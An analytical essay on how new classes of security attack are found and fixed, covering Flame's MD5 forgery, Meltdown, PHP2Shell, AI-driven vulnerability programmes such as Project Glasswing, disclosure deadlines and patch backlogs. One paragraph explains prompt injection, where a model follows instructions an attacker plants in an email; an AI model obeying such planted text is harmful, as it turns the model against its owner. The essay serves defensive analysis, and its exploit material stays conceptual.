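A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. When a company signs a file digitally, it signs the fingerprint, so the signature is equally valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. MD5, a hash function from 1991, became the usual choice for signatures. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first pairs of files with the same MD5 fingerprint, but the files could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues removed that limit with a method that let an attacker choose two different beginnings and calculate what to add so that the fingerprints matched. By 2009 a team had used this method to create a false certificate authority, the kind of body that vouches for websites.

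Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008, but it overlooked a service that issued software licences. In May 2012 researchers found Flame, a piece of espionage malware that had been active since at least 2010, mostly in Iran. Its makers had got that service to sign a harmless certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint as one they could use to sign code. Flame then posed as a Windows update to infect other computers on the same network.

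Stevens reports in *Counter-cryptanalysis* that Flame's makers used an unknown variant of his own attack instead of copying the published method. He found this with a check he had built, which tests whether a single file was made as half of a matching pair. The known attacks depend on a small number of useful differences between the two files, so the check can try them one by one. This let him reconstruct part of the missing certificate and identify the attack as a new variant. eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* quotes his view that Flame's makers may have been developing it before June 2009, when he published the details of his improved version.

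At the time Stevens told CWI, his research institute in Amsterdam, that the variant had required world-class cryptanalysis. A closer study by Fillinger and Stevens (2015), *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, made it look less advanced. They estimate that each forged pair took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, roughly 27 times the work of the best published method, and they see clear expertise but no sign of superior techniques. Since a free public tool could have produced the forgery from mid-2009, the makers may simply have used an attack they already had.

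Flame is better evidence that known flaws are repaired slowly than that governments are ahead of open research, which people often cite it to prove. Its technique was new, but the class of attack was already public, and the attackers succeeded because Windows still trusted MD5 signatures eight years after MD5 was first broken. Software makers could not easily stop accepting these signatures, because many old files carry them and nobody can tell a genuine old file from a recent forgery without a check like Stevens's.

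### Classes too recent for their secrets to be out

Researchers who publish their findings also appear to have been first with three newer classes. In 2014 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described Rowhammer. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if it has no permission to change them. Google's Project Zero showed the next year that a program could use this to take over a computer.

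Meltdown and Spectre became public in January 2018. Modern processors save time by starting work before they know whether a program needs it or is allowed to do it. They throw away the results if the work was unneeded or not allowed, but traces remain in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing later reads. Processors had worked this way since the mid-1990s. In 2017, three teams, including Project Zero, independently found Meltdown.

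Prompt injection affects programs built on language models. A model reads its owner's instructions and outside text, such as an incoming email, as one stream, so it may follow instructions that an attacker writes into the email. Researchers described this publicly in 2022, and Willison named it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation, and developers can so far only reduce the risk.

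Nobody is known to have found Meltdown for about 20 years, and then three teams found it within months, after published research on processor caches had made the last step easier. Differential cryptanalysis also surfaced in several places between 1988 and 1990. These cases suggest that once the groundwork is public, many searchers may be able to find a new class at about the same time, and some of them may work for intelligence agencies. What such agencies knew about processors in 2017 may not become public for decades, if ever.

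### The odds for the next class

The biggest gap in this record is secret use that nobody discovered. An attacker who found a class first and was never caught is missing from the record, and a researcher who finds the same class later gets the credit. People also did all the searching in these cases. Shared-parser confusion, the closest thing to a class found with AI, is too recent to add much evidence. The cases are not a random sample either, since they are famous partly because of how they turned out.

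Counting the three newer classes, open researchers or defenders were the first known finders in all eight cases. This record is compatible with anything from an even race to a large lead for defenders, because attackers may have been first in cases where no evidence came out. If attackers were really first half the time, and evidence of it came out in only one such case in ten, defenders would still appear to be first 95 percent of the time, and a record of eight out of eight would come up about two times in three. Someone who began undecided between that possibility and defenders always being first should end up only about 60 percent confident in the latter.

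These cases show more about what happens after the discovery. IBM protected its own product against the class before releasing the product. Operating-system makers had software fixes for Meltdown ready at about the time it was published. In the other cases, defenders knew of the class but left systems fully or partly exposed, because the fix was expensive or inconvenient, or because few people had read the warning.

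AI could change the last of these reasons most. Attackers took 16 years to use buffer overflows in a famous attack and 35 to spread a virus through compiler files, at least partly because few of them had come across the idea. A model trained on the old reports can suggest such an attack to anyone who asks, much as Codex combined two published techniques into the HTTP/2 Bomb. Defenders can ask the same model, but they would still have to replace the machines, change the language or stop accepting the old signatures. The history therefore suggests that defenders have perhaps an even chance or better of knowing about the next class first, but a lower chance of closing it before somebody attacks, except in products they can still redesign before release.

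## Head starts, disclosure and the time it takes to fix

The maintainers of PHP had known for two years about the main flaw that attackers went after in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, they did not worry about it at first, then debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. The foundation behind PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and about 70 percent of websites run on the language. The flaw was still unpatched when researchers used AI to work out how to exploit it, so the maintainers' head start did not protect users.

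### PHP2Shell

The flaw appears when PHP runs out of memory and jumps to its clean-up routine. If PHP was halfway through building a piece of data, the routine treats the unfinished data as complete, which a skilled attacker can use to run commands on the server. A related flaw lets one visitor's request use data left over from an earlier one. Researchers at Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz reported both flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell.

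The plan was to publish the flaws and the fixes together on 22 October. Details leaked on the discussion site Hacker News two days early, according to *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide from the testing company Pentest-Tools.com, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Somebody began scanning the internet for vulnerable servers five and a half hours before the fix came out. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* reports that on 17 October, three days before the leak, Amazon's cloud division recorded an attempt on one of its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attacks. It is unclear whether the attacker had found the flaw independently or had heard about it from someone who was preparing the fix.

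The early attempts may all have failed. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, a Czech news report, says the sample exploits circulating before the release did not work. The first confirmed success was against a server running PHP 8.4.26, the last version before the fix. Owners who updated promptly were therefore probably safe, but many could not do so. About 73 percent of PHP installations ran versions that PHP no longer supported. For PHP 7.4 to 8.1, the developers published only source code changes, which owners had to build themselves or get from a supplier. They published nothing for older versions. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Linux distributors had received the patches in advance, but a popular volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no update ready on the day of the release.

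### Why a class takes longer to close than a bug

One group of developers could write the official fix for PHP2Shell, but a new attack class can affect many vendors' products, as the HTTP/2 memory attack did. Anyone who wants to keep the class secret until every vendor is ready has to wait for the slowest.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's head-start programme, puts the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. Suppose software makers work independently and their patch times follow an exponential distribution with that average. One maker then has an 88 percent chance of finishing within 30 days. The chance that all finish in that time is 29 percent for ten makers and 0.2 percent for fifty. Within 90 days, the chance is 98 percent for ten makers and 92 percent for fifty.

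The deadlines are getting shorter, however. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will aim from January 2027 to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days, and of other flaws after 45, instead of the usual 90. Shorter deadlines suit a single bug that somebody else may find at any moment. For a pattern that affects many projects at once, Anthropic says it may depart from these deadlines so it can notify and support every maintainer before publication, but it doesn't say how long it would wait.

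Waiting is also risky, because any maker who learns of the class might leak it. If each of fifty makers has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 64 percent. PHP2Shell leaked, and so did the second Dirty Frag flaw during its embargo, though far fewer people were involved.

Some classes of attack also need a redesign to fix. The out-of-memory flaw comes from an old decision about how PHP handles errors, and third-party extensions had come to depend on how PHP worked. A maker can often fix a single bug with a few lines that nobody else notices, but removing its cause may break software the maker has never seen.

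Attackers also learn more from a report on a class of attack than from a report on one bug. A single bug affects one product, and its users can install the fix. Once attackers know about a class, they can look for it everywhere, including in programs that companies wrote for their own use. Nobody can warn the owners of those programs in advance, because nobody outside the companies knows the programs exist.

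### Who gets the head start

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use strong models before other people can. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which used Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could lead to catastrophe if attacked successfully, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

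Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and two hundred partners can't substitute for all of them. In August 2026 Anthropic began sharing the newer Mythos 5 in a more limited way. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers can have the model scan their code but receive only its findings.

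When OpenAI launched Daybreak in May, organisations had to request a scan or contact the sales team, The Hacker News (2026) reported. In June OpenAI fully released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for security work, but only to verified defenders and with extra monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses particularly risky requests, such as looking for weak points in live systems, SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI now works through security and consulting firms such as IBM and Accenture to reach more defenders, and concedes that "too many defenders still lack access".

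Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. OpenAI's researchers used a Daybreak model to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of its sandboxes. When OpenAI described the work, Google had fixed one flaw and the other was still going through disclosure.

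It is harder to tell how much the programmes fixed. Codex Security, the scanning tool at the centre of Daybreak, had examined more than 30 million code changes in 30,000 codebases by June. OpenAI reports that people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed and that software had classified more than 500,000 as fixed. The larger figure depends on how accurate the software is, and neither can be turned into a success rate without the total number of findings. Anthropic's progress report gives no total for its partners' repairs, but notes that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

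The head start is worth more the longer it lasts, and a slow fix uses part of it up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. For some purposes, its rivals were quicker. By August, researchers had used OpenAI's and Google's models to build the WordPress and PHP exploits, so for perhaps four months Glasswing gave defenders something others couldn't get.

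### The 23,000 findings and the 126 records

The best public data on repairs come from Anthropic's search of open-source software, which it ran alongside the partners' searches of their own code. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, compared its results with the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 126 published CVE records against more than 23,000 findings, or about half a percent. That low share makes the project look like a failure or an exaggeration.

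But the two numbers count different things. The larger, 23,019, is how many possible flaws of any severity the model had flagged in more than 1,000 projects by 22 May. People had checked 1,752 of those it rated high or critical, and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as at least high severity. By the same day, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97, according to the totals that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

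The 126 records are therefore better compared with the roughly 1,600 reports, which gives 8 percent. This is a lower bound on the share of reported flaws that were real, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without asking for a record, and the 90-day deadline for many of the reports had not passed when Garrity published in late July. His complaint about openness was stronger, because more than 150 findings were past their deadline and Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of findings since May.

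By November the totals had grown, as Anthropic (2026) shows on the same dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws suspected by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more.

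Outsiders dispute these figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. The dashboard's total of patched flaws, however, rose by 208 over the same weeks. Anthropic's records also seem to miss some successes, since VulnCheck credits the company with 442 CVE records and the dashboard lists 230. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the earlier data and objected that Anthropic releases too little for others to check. The exact number of fixes is uncertain, but even the highest count is a small part of the flaws defenders already know about.

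Confirmed flaws also wait to be reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that process. Some of the remaining 4,100 are duplicates, and Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay. Until the rest are reported, Anthropic and the firms hold a large collection of real vulnerabilities that the software's makers may not know about, and anyone who stole it could start attacking immediately.

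Waiting also gives other people time to find the same flaws. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those duplicate discoveries were harmless, but an attacker who found one of the waiting flaws would not have announced it.

### Where repairs get stuck

The delay in fixing a flaw includes the time to write the patch and the time to install it. Before the patch comes out, an attacker has to discover the flaw independently or hear of it through a leak. Once it is out, anyone can work backwards from the fix, as SiCk did with the IPsec flaw, and The Decoder reported that AI could do this in 30 minutes. A day spent waiting for a patch to be installed is therefore usually more dangerous than a day spent writing it.

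Patches take a long time to write mainly because maintainers are so busy. Several told Anthropic that they were at their limit, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The two-week average is probably too low for the whole queue, because it can only include flaws that have been patched. When Anthropic gave that figure, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws it had reported.

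Wrong or exaggerated reports use up the same time. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3 percent in those categories. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that leaves much of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers judged that 19 of the 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. Projects that people have studied less closely than curl may get a higher share of useful reports.

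Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because companies control their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

AI can take over part of the volunteers' work. Many Glasswing partners have Mythos Preview write patches, and Anthropic attaches a suggested patch to its reports where it can. OpenAI has started Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, a project that Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* describes as a collaboration with researchers and maintainers. But somebody who understands the program still has to decide whether a patch is right. The first repair of the IPsec flaw made Fragnesia possible, and an AI that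 writes patches in bulk could make such mistakes faster than tired maintainers can catch them.

The organisations that run the software can also have good reasons to patch slowly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The update wasn't fixing a vulnerability, but it showed the danger of updating every machine at once. A hospital that tests each patch for a week protects itself against that danger, but it also gives attackers a week to use the published flaw. Garrity notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the riskiest flaws in as little as three days.

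Some of these delays are more organisational than technical. In June the Linux Foundation and about 20 members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles security reports for critical open-source projects. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) says Akrites will offer a single process for coordinated disclosure. This could help most with a new class of attack, where the finder would otherwise have to track down each maintainer and agree on a disclosure date with all of them.

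Big service providers can shorten the delay for customers who do nothing. When PHP2Shell came out, Cloudflare updated its filters to block the known forms of the attack for all customers, including those on its free plan. The filters protect sites that still run the vulnerable version, but only against forms of the attack that Cloudflare recognises.

### What attackers have done so far

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) tests whether vulnerabilities that AI helped to find are especially dangerous. Garrity combined a list from researchers at Berkeley with his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic, which gave 1,061 vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, in products as varied as Windows, the Linux kernel and Ghost, a publishing platform. Across all vulnerabilities, the number that attackers newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4 percent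 of the number published.

The result is reassuring about what happens after defenders find and publish a flaw. It is weak evidence about attackers who use AI, because the list contains only flaws that somebody publicly credited to AI, and a criminal has no reason to do that. The count will also rise, since exploitation is often discovered months after a flaw is published.

New CVE records grew by 45 percent over the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws grew by only 10 percent. The security company Rapid7, which uses a narrower count, found 40 in the second quarter, roughly the same as before. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. For about 23 percent, the first evidence of an attack dated from the day of publication or earlier. That share, down from 29 percent in 2025, is the closest measure in these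 data of how often attackers were first.

In at least one case, attackers probably used AI to find a vulnerability themselves. In May 2026 Google's researchers reported what they think is the first zero-day exploit built with AI. ITPro reported in a headline that the world "narrowly avoided a 'mass exploitation event'". Garrity's list would include such a flaw only if somebody publicly credited its discovery to AI.

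Most of the other public cases of 2026 resemble Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, where attackers used what defenders had found. PHP2Shell probably does too. Garrity concluded in July that AI discovery was overhyped relative to the evidence, and that giving defenders better models was more likely to help defenders than attackers. His data support this for the first half of the year. Three months later, PHP2Shell showed how much damage one discovery by defenders could do if its release went wrong.

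### Three responses to a new class

Defenders can repair each vulnerable product, remove a condition that the attack depends on, or limit what an attacker can do after getting in. These approaches differ in how much defenders must know beforehand.

| Response | What defenders must know | Use against a class nobody has named |
|---|---|---|
| Repair each instance | The particular flaw | Only where a search happens to find an instance |
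| Remove a condition | A feature or practice that attacks depend on | Works if the class needs the same condition |
| Contain the damage | What needs protecting, and from which other systems | Works unless the class breaks the barrier or does its harm at the point of entry |

Patching normally repairs individual instances of a flaw. It is precise and seldom disrupts anything, but it leaves every undiscovered instance open, and a new class may have thousands of instances.

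Removing a condition can protect against flaws that nobody has found. One of the stopgaps for PHP2Shell was to switch off a feature that reports the progress of file uploads. Soon afterwards, another PHP flaw was found that let attackers run commands on some servers. It had no patch yet, and PHP's developers recommended switching off the same feature. Owners who had already done so were protected before they heard of the new flaw, while those who had only installed the October update were not. The RxRPC half of Dirty Frag did not affect most Linux distributions because they had never included the module.

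In both examples, the defenders avoided the attack by doing without something, without having to understand the attack. Removing unneeded features is therefore one of the easiest protections against unknown classes of attack, but it does not help when the attack uses a feature that everybody needs. Larger changes of this kind take more work. Rewriting old programs in languages that prevent memory errors, which Anthropic suggests AI can speed up, would eliminate the errors behind most of the published finds on its dashboard. It would not have stopped the HTTP/2 memory attack, in which the servers used memory as their programmers intended.

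Containment requires the least knowledge of the attack. PHP2Shell lets an attacker run commands with whatever permissions PHP has on the server. If PHP can read only one website's files, the attacker gets only those, but if PHP can reach the company's payroll, so can the attacker. The owner can restrict these permissions without knowing how somebody might break in. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs, among other measures, partly because they work even when a patch comes late. In October the British and European cybersecurity agencies went further and advised owners who couldn't patch at once to consider disconnecting their systems from the internet, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*.

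Containment also fails in predictable ways. It can't undo harm at the point of entry, such as a crashed server or the theft of passwords that the server handles. It doesn't stop a class of attack that targets the barrier itself, as Meltdown did with the separation between programs and the operating system. And a barrier between two systems achieves little if the same attack works on both. Suppose a company divides its customer records equally among 50 servers. An attacker who finds a flaw that only one server has gets 2 percent of the records. If all 50 run the same version of PHP and accept requests from the internet, an attacker with PHP2Shell can get all the records. Against a new class, the parts of a system need to differ in the software that an attacker reaches first, or sit behind a barrier that works in a different way.

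Containment involves no fix delay when an attack comes, because the barrier is already in place. But setting it up takes months or years, since someone must first work out which programs need which permissions. Organisations with old systems and few security staff are the least likely to have done that work, and they are also the last to install patches.
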